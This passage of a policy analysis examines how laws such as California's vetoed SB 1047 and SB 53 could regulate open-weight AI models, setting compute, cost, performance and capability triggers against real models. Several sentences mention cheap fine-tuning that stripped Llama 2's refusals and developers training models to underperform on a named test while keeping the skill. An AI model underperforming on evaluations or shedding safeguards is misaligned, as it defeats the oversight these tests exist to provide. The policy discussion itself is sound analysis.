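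Trials with novices leave out people who already have laboratory skills. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers have the skills to assemble an influenza virus. Hands-on work is not the main obstacle for these researchers, and they can recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues point out that AI has helped trained researchers in other studies, perhaps because they can judge its suggestions. Very few scientists would want to cause a pandemic, but tests on beginners provide almost no evidence of how much a model would help one who did.

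Open release may also make the most difference for this group. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Anthropic could not have blocked them if they had been running a downloaded model.

### Why defence is slower than in software

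Responding to a new disease requires physical work at every stage, unlike updating software. Gopal and colleagues point to Covid-19, whose new variants spread around the world in weeks, while vaccines and other countermeasures took more than a year to develop and distribute. AI may speed up vaccine design, but people still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to patients.

Physical work also slows attackers, which is why the laboratory trial produced so few successes. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, because an infectious virus then copies itself. If cases double every week, a ten-week delay in responding multiplies them about a thousandfold (2¹⁰), unless immunity or changes in behaviour slow the spread.

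The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore helps defenders less here than in cybersecurity. Four to seven months is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine at the pace achieved for Covid-19, and defenders might not know which disease to prepare for. They would need protections already in place that work against many diseases, such as early detection, stocks of protective equipment, and checks by the companies that sell synthetic DNA. Those checks apply to every buyer, whichever model the buyer has used.

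## What would California's SB 1047 have required of a later Llama?

California state senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have regulated dangerous AI models that did not yet exist. The legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), is detailed enough to work out what Meta would have had to do before publishing a much larger Llama, and which Llamas the bill would not have covered.

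Wiener said that he supported open source and that his goal was "not to shut down open source", according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Meta still thought the bill would discourage it. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a June 2024 letter from Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer. Sherman wrote that Meta shared Wiener's aim of developing advanced models safely, but he objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and to a mandate to meet testing standards that did not yet exist. Wiener replied that the bill did not ban open sourcing.

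### The trigger

A statute's trigger is the test that decides which models it covers. SB 1047's had two parts, and a model had to meet both. Training had to use more than 10²⁶ operations, and that much computing had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. If C is the number of operations and p is the price of one operation in dollars, the bill covered a model when

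C > 10²⁶ and p × C > 100,000,000

Understanding AI reported that 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in July 2024. At that price, the bill's compute and cost thresholds would have covered nearly the same models. As computing gets cheaper, a model can pass the compute threshold without reaching the cost threshold. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI writer who supported the bill, cites a rough estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations. At that lower price, a developer could use about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations before reaching $100 million.

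From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reviewed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations every year. It could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, which would have risen with inflation. Once $100 million bought more than 10²⁶ operations, lowering the operations threshold would have had no effect, so in practice the agency could only have narrowed the law.

### What Meta would have had to do

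Training a later Llama with 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations, ten times the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, would have cost about $380 million at mid-2024 prices. The bill would have covered the model even if computing had become 70 per cent cheaper by the time Meta trained it.

Before training began, Meta would have had to secure the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety and security protocol, with redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety. The protocol would have had to describe how Meta would test the model and how the tests would account for later modification. The bill's definition of modification included fine-tuning, adding tools and removing safeguards.

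Before releasing the weights, Meta would have had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It would also have had to take reasonable care to build in safeguards and to make any harm traceable to the model. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After release, Meta would have had to undergo yearly outside audits, submit a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior executive, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

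The bill did not require a licence or official approval, which is a problem for open weights because nobody can recall them after release. California's attorney general would have received the redacted protocol before training and could have asked for the full version. But Meta would not have had to submit its first statement of compliance, with its risk assessment, until 30 days after release. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release, but would have needed to learn of the danger in time, perhaps from a whistleblower protected by the bill.

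### What counted as a critical harm

The definition covered four kinds of harm:

- Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them.
- Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a human who did the same would have committed a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence.
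- Other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties". It allowed for a "series of cyberattacks", so the damage from smaller attacks could have added up to $500 million. It is unclear whether break-ins by unconnected criminals, like those of autumn 2026, would have counted as a series, and many of their victims would not have counted as critical infrastructure.

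Some exclusions brought the bill's definition of critical harm close to marginal risk. A harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or if the developer's release had not materially enabled it. Nathan Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that harm from a weapon made by piecing together obscure virology papers would still count, because an ordinary person could not do that. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

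The bill counted information as available elsewhere only if people could get it from sources other than covered models. A developer therefore could not have excused its model by pointing to another covered model that already gave out the same information. This would have partly prevented each release in a series from looking harmless merely because it was compared with the previous one. But models too small to be covered still counted as other sources. If a small open-weight model already gave ordinary users the same information, harm caused by a larger model repeating it would not have been a critical harm under the bill.

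### Copies that Meta does not control

The final text of SB 1047 required that a developer be able to carry out a full shutdown only of training, of models it controlled, and of derivative models it controlled. Meta would have had to be able to stop copies of a later Llama on its own servers, but not copies on other people's computers, which many critics had feared the bill would cover. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* points out that this exempted open-weight models from a safety requirement that closed models had to meet in full, even though open-weight models are the ones nobody can shut down.

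A developer's responsibility for harm extended beyond the models it controlled. The bill treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model, and whoever fine-tuned it as its developer, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Anyone who spent less on fine-tuning had no duties as a developer. According to Mowshowitz, the original developer remained responsible for these cheaper versions, so Meta would have had to consider what a criminal could do to its model for a few hundred dollars.

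The wording does not quite achieve this. It defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. At mid-2024 prices, $10 million bought about 10²⁵ operations. Read literally, the definition covers only fine-tuning that used between about 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so it omits the $200 fine-tuning that removed Llama 2's refusals.

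This looks like a drafting mistake. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. A court would probably have read the bill the same way, because it required developers to test for every kind of modification and directed courts to interpret it liberally. The original model might also have "materially enabled" the harm, whether or not the altered copy counted as a derivative. Still, a company facing a large claim could have argued for the literal reading.

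Meta could not have used its licence to avoid liability, because the bill voided any term that shifted liability to users in exchange for access. If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For the hypothetical Llama, those limits come to $38 million and $114 million. The attorney general could also have sought compensation for the harm and punitive damages, either of which might have been far larger than the penalties.

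### What the amendments changed

Some of the fiercest criticism of SB 1047 concerned provisions that the legislature later removed. The table compares earlier versions with the final text.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations, or performance similar to what that much training would have produced in 2024 | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million |
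| Duty of care | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid it |
| When a fine-tuned copy becomes someone else's responsibility | Above 25% of the original training compute, then at 3 × 10²⁵ operations | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations, if the cost also exceeds $10 million |
| Models with no hazardous capability | Exempt from most duties if the developer could give reasonable assurance of this | No exemption |
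| Penalties | Possible without harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, under a new nine-member board |

In August, an amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which shifted attention from the model to the developer's conduct. Assurance would have required a developer to be able to justify a claim about the model, while under reasonable care a court would have asked whether the developer took the precautions a sensible person would have taken in its position. The bill listed factors for the court to weigh, including the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers.

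The difference was smaller than some critics suggested. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* notes that the earlier wording expressly did not require full certainty. The August amendment also kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

The removal in June of the clause on similar performance mattered much more for later models. That clause would have brought more models under the bill every year, as developers learned to get the same performance from less compute. Without it, the bill would have covered fewer of the models at any given level of ability over time, because cheaper computing also raised the number of operations a developer could use before spending $100 million. Mowshowitz called this change "The Big Flip" and thought it severely weakened the bill. Understanding AI suggested it might make the law toothless.

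### Would the bill have covered any actual Llama?

The table applies the 10²⁶ test to the compute estimates for Meta's larger models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁶ | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% | No |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 4% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 2% | No |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (not released) | at least 5.2 × 10²⁵ | at least 52% | Not on the minimum figure |
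| Hypothetical Llama with ten times the compute of Llama 3.1 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 380% | Yes, if it cost more than $100 million |

So the bill would not have covered any Llama 4 model that Meta released. That would be true even if the two released models, Scout and Maverick, had learned partly from Behemoth and the law had counted Behemoth's training too. The estimates for all three models add up to only about 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶. Behemoth alone would have needed about 58 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, nearly twice the minimum that Meta gave.

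Understanding AI wrote in 2024 that it was easy to imagine Meta's next generation exceeding the bill's limit. That was reasonable, since training compute had grown quickly up to Llama 3.1, and reaching the limit would have taken only 2.6 times as much as that model used. Instead, Meta switched to mixtures of experts, and the training compute of its released models fell. Scout and Maverick are also below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of the bill's limit.

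Muse Spark Open would probably have escaped as well. With 42 billion active parameters, to reach 10²⁶ operations it would have needed

10²⁶ / (6 × 42 × 10⁹) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴

or about 400 trillion tokens, some 25 times as many as Llama 3.1. Unless Meta spent an extraordinary amount of computing on the later stages of its training, it was below the trigger.

### Could anyone vouch for a modified copy?

The most serious practical complaint was that a developer cannot know what other people will do to its model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by legislative staff who supported the bill, took this complaint seriously. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, begin to change a model's behaviour.

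SB 1047 set its fine-tuning threshold at 30 per cent of the 10²⁶ operations in its main threshold. For a model trained on 13 trillion tokens, 30 per cent is 3.9 trillion tokens, about 20 million times the amount that begins to change the model's behaviour. The original developer would have been responsible for every version fine-tuned with an amount between those two, and the committee doubted that the developer could guarantee the safety of them all.

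Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which all work on open-source software or models, told Wiener in August that they supported responsible development but said the bill still needed significant changes to avoid harming the open-source community. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) also wrote to Wiener and, as an example of how developers respond to strict rules, cited Meta's recent decision not to release its advanced multimodal models in Europe because of regulation there.

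Supporters answered that SB 1047 did not require developers to guarantee anything. Calvin wrote that a developer would be liable only if its model had materially enabled the attacker, and not if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Mowshowitz added that a developer would be liable only if it had also failed to take reasonable care, so a criminal's misuse of the model would not be enough on its own.

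That answer works for a model of modest ability. Meta could test an altered copy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and if the copy could do little harm, publish the weights with a good record of the care it had taken. But if the altered copy could help somebody cause mass casualties, no known safeguard would have kept the published version safe, and Meta would have struggled to show that the remaining risk was reasonable. The critics were therefore right that the bill would have prevented open release of the most dangerous models. The reason would have been the models' capabilities, and Meta could still have offered them as closed models if its other safeguards were adequate.

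### Trucks and bombs

Understanding AI compared large models to trucks, which are useful but can be filled with fertiliser and diesel fuel and turned into bombs. If manufacturers had to certify that nobody would do this, they might be unable to sell trucks. A future Llama might likewise help someone carry out a cyberattack that causes $500 million in damage while helping many more people defend their systems, and it was unclear whether a court would let Meta count those benefits against the harm.

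The article appeared in July, when the bill still required reasonable assurance. The August change to reasonable care gave Meta a better argument, because courts applying that standard commonly weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk it prevents. But the bill's list of factors did not include a model's benefits, so a cautious lawyer might still have worried.

The analogy also depends on how much the model contributes. A truck is easy to replace and rarely what a bomber lacks, so a ban on trucks would cost a great deal and prevent few attacks. A model that only repeats public information is like the truck, and the bill excluded that kind of help. If a model supplied the skill an attacker lacked, it would be more like the explosive, which most countries restrict.

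### A freeze at the level of 2024?

The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* warned that the bill seemed intended "to freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level". The alliance, a group of companies and universities that included Meta, was responding to a version of the bill that covered any model that performed similarly to one trained using 10²⁶ operations. That version also seemed to require developers to shut down copies they no longer held.

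The warning had some merit for that version, although even then the bill would have regulated models above the 2024 level, not banned them. The amendments addressed most of the concern. Under the final text, open-weight models could become more capable every year without new duties, as long as their developers spent no more than $100 million on computing. Muse Spark Open is a likely example.

### Should a model that the bill stops have been stopped?

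Understanding AI quotes Mowshowitz as saying that if SB 1047 stopped a release, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". In his guide, Mowshowitz argues that a developer who cannot take reasonable care against catastrophe has a real problem with its plan, whatever the law says, and that ordinary negligence law already imposes the same duty. He considers transparency the bill's main contribution, because it would have required developers to publish their plans and a risk assessment.

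Mowshowitz's argument is persuasive if companies and courts judge the risks correctly. But a company decides before any court does, and it may withhold a safe model because its lawyers are unsure. This is more likely with an open release, because most of the benefits of a free model go to its users while the developer would bear the liability. The developer therefore has reason to be more cautious than would be best for society. For the very largest disasters, the threat of damages may instead deter a company too little, because it cannot pay more than it owns. The argument justifies stopping negligent releases, but it does not show that the bill would have stopped only those.

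### Was Newsom right about size and cost?

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions, and ignored whether people were using them in high-risk settings.

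Later events support much of the first objection. Muse Spark Open probably fell below the trigger, yet it is far more capable than Llama 3.1, which used more than a third of the threshold compute. Developers have learned to get more from each operation, which a fixed threshold doesn't reflect. The Government Operations Agency could not have corrected the problem, because only the legislature could lower the $100 million figure. Wiener had removed the clause on similar performance under pressure from the bill's critics. That clause would have dealt with the problem, but it would have made the test vaguer.

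The claim that smaller, specialised models might be even more dangerous has less support. The models that caused alarm about hacking in 2026, such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were general-purpose systems from leading companies. A test based on cost may well cover the first model to reach a dangerous level, but it is more likely to miss a cheaper open-weight model that reaches the same level some months later, and nobody can reverse an open-weight release.

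SB 1047 used both compute and an evaluation of a system's actual risks, which Newsom also presented as alternatives. The bill used compute and cost to determine which developers had to run tests, then used the risk that remained after testing to determine whether they could release the model. The developer of a large model with no dangerous abilities would have faced paperwork and an audit but could still have released it. Since the compute and cost trigger missed some dangerous models, there was reason to widen it or add a second one, rather than leave the largest models uncovered as well. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* quotes a similar complaint from Wiener, that Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for doing too little and for going too far.

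Newsom suggested looking instead at where people use a system. That approach suits a hospital or bank that deploys a model for a known purpose, but it is much harder to apply to the developer of an open-weight model, which does not know who will download the weights or what they will do with them. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts whose recommendations shaped SB 53, the narrower transparency law that California adopted in 2025.

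## How can a statute cover models that do not exist yet?

A legislature that wants to cover future models has to decide when to act and how to describe models nobody has built. Even a good trigger is useless if the law takes effect after the weights are public. A good trigger is also hard to write, and the one in SB 1047 would have missed every Llama that Meta released.

### Too early or too late

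Bengio and colleagues call the timing problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early can entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of a draft of that bill, quotes the first edition of their report. The wording there was milder about early measures, which might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", but stronger about delay, which could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leapt suddenly.

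The newer warning about entrenchment fits SB 1047 well. If Newsom had signed the bill, its $100 million threshold would have weakened over time, and companies whose models fell below it would have had good reason to resist any legislative attempt to tighten it.

Although amending or repealing a bad law may take years, a legislature can do it, whereas it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. This favours legislating early when the possible loss is very large, just as it can favour delaying a release, but it doesn't justify a law that would not have prevented the release.

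*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, considered whether the government should restrict powerful open-weight models. Its chapter *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* weighed three courses: restricting the weights, evaluating models continuously while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended continuous evaluation. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It left open restriction as a response if monitoring showed that the risks had grown enough, but did not specify a threshold.

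That conclusion was reasonable at the time, since Kapoor and colleagues had found five months earlier that open models added little risk when used to search for software flaws. CAISI, which is in the same department as NTIA, has since done some of the monitoring.

Monitoring protects people only if the government can respond before the developer publishes the weights. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within eleven days of launching the model on its own service, so a government that discovered a danger by testing it would have had little time to respond. Closed models give an earlier warning, because open-weight models have lately taken 4 to 7 months to match them on hacking. But California took about a year after the veto to enact SB 53. At that speed, a legislature that started work when a closed model first showed a dangerous skill would finish 5 to 8 months after an open-weight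 model had it too. An agency could act in time only if it already had the power to delay a release, so a policy of watching and responding seems to need a law granting that power from the start.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue against waiting for clear evidence of harm. They accept that nobody has seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but deny that this shows the models are safe. They would put the burden of proof on developers, who should publish advanced models only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. NTIA would instead leave weights unrestricted until somebody shows a danger. Current tests are poor at showing safety, so where the burden falls could decide many cases.

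### Duties that lie dormant

A legislature can also pass a law now that takes effect only when a model reaches a stated capability. For example, a statute could forbid anyone to publish a model if an altered copy can break into Zero Energy, a simulated network with no planted weakness. GPT-6 broke into it, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did not. Until an open-weight model reaches that level, developers would only have to run the test. People who think the danger is speculative would give up little by agreeing to the ban, since they expect no model to meet the condition.

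Many companies have voluntarily adopted commitments of this kind. Bengio and colleagues count twelve that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and Meta's frameworks include such commitments. But a company can ignore its policy or apply it privately. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its framework, though the framework had not promised to publish one. They add that one company is free to release a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. A statute could set the same condition for every developer it covers.

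The duty to test must take effect before the ban does, however, because somebody has to keep looking for the capability. The legislature also has to choose the test before anyone has seen the danger. If a model turned out to be dangerous in a way the test didn't measure, the ban would never take effect.

### Training compute and cost

Almost every other kind of duty needs a trigger too. The SB 53 draft listed factors for California's attorney general to consider when revising that bill's trigger, including whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. These criteria are sensible, but a trigger also has to identify dangerous models, and the figures that are easiest to check are often poor measures of danger.

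Training compute fits the attorney general's list well, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before it starts. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the EU's AI Act relies on this, since training takes planning and developers allocate the computing in advance. The EU threshold creates only a presumption, so a developer whose model exceeds it can still argue that the model is an exception.

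A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate in two ways. The committee's analysis cites a projection that by 2030 some models will use about 10,000 times as much compute as in 2023, so the threshold may come to cover many models that are ordinary by then. Meanwhile, developers learn to get the same ability from less compute, so capable models slip under it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model makes about 2.5 times better use of its training compute than Kimi K2, released a year earlier. That is one company's estimate of its own progress, but if every year brought the same gain, performance that once took 10²⁶ operations would after three years take

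10²⁶ / 2.5³ ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁴

or about one-sixteenth as many.

Pretraining also accounts for a shrinking share of the compute spent before release. The committee wrote in 2025 that progress was mostly due to scaling up training resources. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that improvements came increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, although more initial training still helped. In July, for example, GLM-5.2 was six points behind Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several general tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows AI hardware, reports that GLM-5.3, which has the same base model as GLM-5.2, drew level with Kimi K3 in August. A statute that counted only pretraining compute would have treated the two GLM models alike.

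A developer can stay below a compute threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, or by starting from weights that another company has published. It can also let the finished model run longer on each answer, which improves results without more training. A statute can count some of the computation used to train the large model or produce the published weights, but outsiders can't check the total unless the developer discloses its training data and methods.

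A threshold based on cost has most of the same weaknesses and some of its own. The developer knows its budget, but the statute has to say whether the cost includes failed runs, experiments and salaries, and how to price computing on chips the developer owns. SB 1047 avoided some of these disputes by multiplying the number of operations by average cloud prices, so a company could not have stayed under the threshold by negotiating a discount. The cost is still hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI needed several assumptions to convert the training compute of the Chinese developers Z.ai (Zhipu) and MiniMax into dollars, even though both had disclosed financial figures. As long as computing gets cheaper, a cost threshold will exempt larger training runs every year.

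### Performance and dangerous capability

A clause dropped from SB 1047 compared a model's performance with that of models trained on 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Understanding AI gave the basic reason for such a test, which is that any danger a model poses comes from its capabilities, not from how much computing its developer bought. Better training methods can't weaken this kind of test, but it may become too strict over time, because phones will eventually run models that perform as well as a leading 2024 model, and defenders will have had years to prepare for them.

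The clause was also vague. It named no model, and a developer would have had to predict how its model compared with a class of models that may have had few or no members. A statute could be more definite by naming a test and a score, but tests change. In February, *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu's technical report on that model, gave the model's score on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index. By July the index had reached version 4.1. A legislature that named version 4.0 would have needed to decide whether scores on version 4.1 counted.

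A high score can also overstate a model's ability. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* puts Kimi K3 fourth of 580 models on version 4.1. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* argues that the model does better on benchmarks than in practice, and that its corrected performance may be about what one would expect for its size. The Decoder notes that it was far behind the leading models in cybersecurity and mathematics. A legal threshold would also give developers, who usually want high scores, a reason to want low ones. A developer could train its model to do badly on the named test while leaving the underlying skill intact, much as refusal training leaves a model with the skills it declines to use.

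Tests of dangerous capabilities come closest to measuring what the law is meant to prevent, but they can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. A developer can also get a reassuring result by making little effort to bring out what the model can do. Independent testing would reduce this second problem, as would requiring tests on a copy altered to stop refusing requests, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do.

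Critics of capability tests usually object that a developer learns the result only after paying for the training. This matters less for open-weight models than for a law that regulates training itself, because publication is the irreversible step and a developer can test the finished model before publishing it. If the result is bad, the developer may still be able to sell access to a closed version. A university or charity that does not sell access would lose more.

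### Revenue and thresholds that an agency can change

The committee's proposed amendments to SB 53 would have added a revenue threshold of $100 million a year to the compute threshold, to avoid overburdening small start-ups. A developer can easily check its revenue in advance from last year's accounts. Revenue gives some indication of whether a developer can afford to comply, but almost none of whether its models are dangerous. A small company, a research institute or a firm with rich investors could publish a dangerous model while earning very little. Open-weight developers may be especially likely to fall below the threshold, since they give away a product that others sell. A large group could also stay below it by putting its AI work into a subsidiary, unless the statute counts the whole group's revenue.

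The SB 53 draft applied its trigger to developers, not individual models. Once a company had trained one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have had to publish reports on its other new general-purpose models too, although it could have explained why some fell outside its safety protocol. This approach is useful for open-weight releases, because a company may keep its largest model closed and release the weights of a smaller one. It would not cover a developer that has never trained a model above the threshold.

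A legislature can also let an agency change the threshold. In principle, such a threshold need never become outdated, and it would miss only what the agency is slow to notice or has no power to include. But developers would have less certainty, because the agency could lower the threshold after they plan a model and before they publish it. Companies would probably try to influence the agency instead of adjusting their models.

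### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 under each trigger

Running two real models through these triggers shows how much depends on the choice. Zhipu's *GLM-5* repository lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters with 40 billion active, the same size as GLM-5, which Zhipu trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. If GLM-5.2 used the same number, its training compute was

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴

The true figure may be higher. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists the training data and methods specific to GLM-5.2 as undisclosed.

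SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. The number of training tokens has to be guessed. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained the previous generation on 15.5 trillion. Training Kimi K3 on the same number would have taken 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and training it on GLM-5's 28.5 trillion would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁵. To reach 10²⁶ operations, it would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Kimi K2.

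The table uses the mid-2024 price of about $100 million for 10²⁶ operations and the hacking results from the joint tests by AISI and CAISI. Claude Opus 4.8 as a standard and half the network attack as a limit are only illustrations. The table does not cover whether the legislature has any authority over a Chinese developer.

| Trigger | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | Probably not (about 6.8 × 10²⁴) | Uncertain (roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵) |
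| More than 10²⁶ operations | No | Almost certainly not |
| Training cost above $100 million | No (about $7 million) | Almost certainly not (roughly $10–18 million) |
| Performs like a model trained on 10²⁶ operations in 2024 | Very likely | Very likely |
| Scores at least as high as Claude Opus 4.8 (55.7) on the general index | No (51.1) | Yes (57.1) |
| Gets halfway through the 32-step network attack | No (step 11) | Yes (step 17) |
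| Turns a known browser flaw into full control of the machine | No (0 of 41) | No (0 of 41) |
| Developer's revenue above $100 million | Depends on Zhipu's accounts | Depends on Moonshot's accounts |
| Agency threshold limited to well-resourced developers at the frontier | Doubtful | Arguable |

The performance clause that Wiener removed from SB 1047 is the only trigger in the table that very likely covers both models, and the trigger in the bill's final version would have covered neither. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, and a model trained in 2024 would probably have been weaker.

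If a legislature had chosen the hacking test for break-ins at small companies, its law would have covered Kimi K3, but the test for attacks through the browser would have left it out. Whether a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover the model depends on how many tokens Moonshot trained it on. If Moonshot used as many as it did for Kimi K2, Kimi K3 falls just short, and about 3 per cent more tokens would put it over.

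Later models built on the same foundations make compute and cost look like worse measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro would rise on those measures only by the amount of its extra training, yet it matched Mythos 5 on network attacks. A statute that required only one assessment of each model family, at the end of pretraining, would have missed this model.

One remedy is to keep SB 1047's two stages, in which developers must test models above a simple threshold and the results determine whether they may publish them, but to lower the threshold. A threshold of 10²⁴ operations would have covered both, along with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and both released Llama 4 models, which were much less capable. Their developers would have had to test models that were probably harmless, and could then have published them. Testing would be a modest burden for Meta but could be a heavy one for a university, because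 a thorough test, like OpenAI's of gpt-oss, has to match what a well-funded attacker could do. The statute could fund testing by small developers, or exempt them, though it would then miss some models.

### Keeping a statute current

One way a legislature can keep a threshold from becoming obsolete is to order a review at fixed intervals. The SB 53 draft required the attorney general to consider updating the definition of a large developer by January 2027 and every year after. A yearly review is frequent for a statute but slow for AI models, since Moonshot went from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro in about three months. Also starting a review whenever a closed model passes a specified test would make better use of the time before an open-weight model passes it.

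An expiry date is the most direct answer to the fear of entrenching a bad measure, because it forces the legislature to decide again. But if the legislature renews the law three months late, a model that someone publishes during the gap stays public after the law returns. Developers could also delay a release until the law expires. It would be safer to keep the old rule in force until the legislature replaces it or votes to end it, though that removes some of the pressure to reconsider. Similarly, the SB 53 draft would have kept its trigger threshold of 10²⁶ operations in force if the attorney general had failed to adopt a new definition on time.

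A statute can also delay the start of a duty. The committee's amendments would have required yearly outside audits only from 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The delay makes sense for audits, but the same delay in a rule on publishing weights would leave several generations of models uncovered.

Letting an agency set the threshold is the quickest way to change it, and the most controversial. Understanding AI reported that the Senate's version of SB 1047 raised fears that overzealous officials would lower the threshold. The objection is serious because an agency that can lower the threshold to catch a cheap but dangerous model can also regulate thousands of harmless ones without another vote by elected officials. A later administration could also raise the threshold until the law covered nobody.

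The SB 53 draft addressed this objection by tightly limiting the attorney general's power. The attorney general had to weigh the listed criteria and could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller developers, or ones significantly behind the frontier, seemed to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general had to report promptly to the legislature with a proposal, but could not regulate them without a new law. Many open-weight developers are smaller or significantly behind the frontier, so for them the draft would have brought back the delay that delegation was meant to avoid.

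Other limits would leave the agency more room to respond. The statute could set a minimum below which the agency may not lower the threshold, and apply each change only to models whose training starts afterwards. For urgent cases, it could let the agency delay the publication of one model's weights for perhaps 90 days, after which the delay would lapse unless the legislature or a court extended it. This power would still require trust in officials' judgment, but an unjustified delay would keep the weights from the public for three months, and the developer could sell access to the model in the meantime.

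### A separate threshold for open weights

All the triggers so far treat open and closed models alike. Tse and colleagues want lower thresholds for open-weight models, and write that nobody had yet set out thresholds specific to such models. Their thresholds would apply to the most capable version that a well-resourced team could make by retraining the weights, not to the model as released.

A law could require extra safeguards for a closed model once it can reach step 24 of the network attack, and set the limit for open weights at step 16 (both thresholds are invented). Kimi K3, which reached step 17, could then remain available through Moonshot's service without extra safeguards, but Moonshot would need to meet further conditions before publishing its weights.

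Tse and colleagues describe those conditions in three zones:

- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable even if people retrain the model maliciously. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and monitoring.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer releases the model in stages, or gives access only to vetted researchers or for approved uses.
- Red: the model has crossed a limit for a particular danger, such as biological threats. The developer suspends the release until it has assessed the model again.

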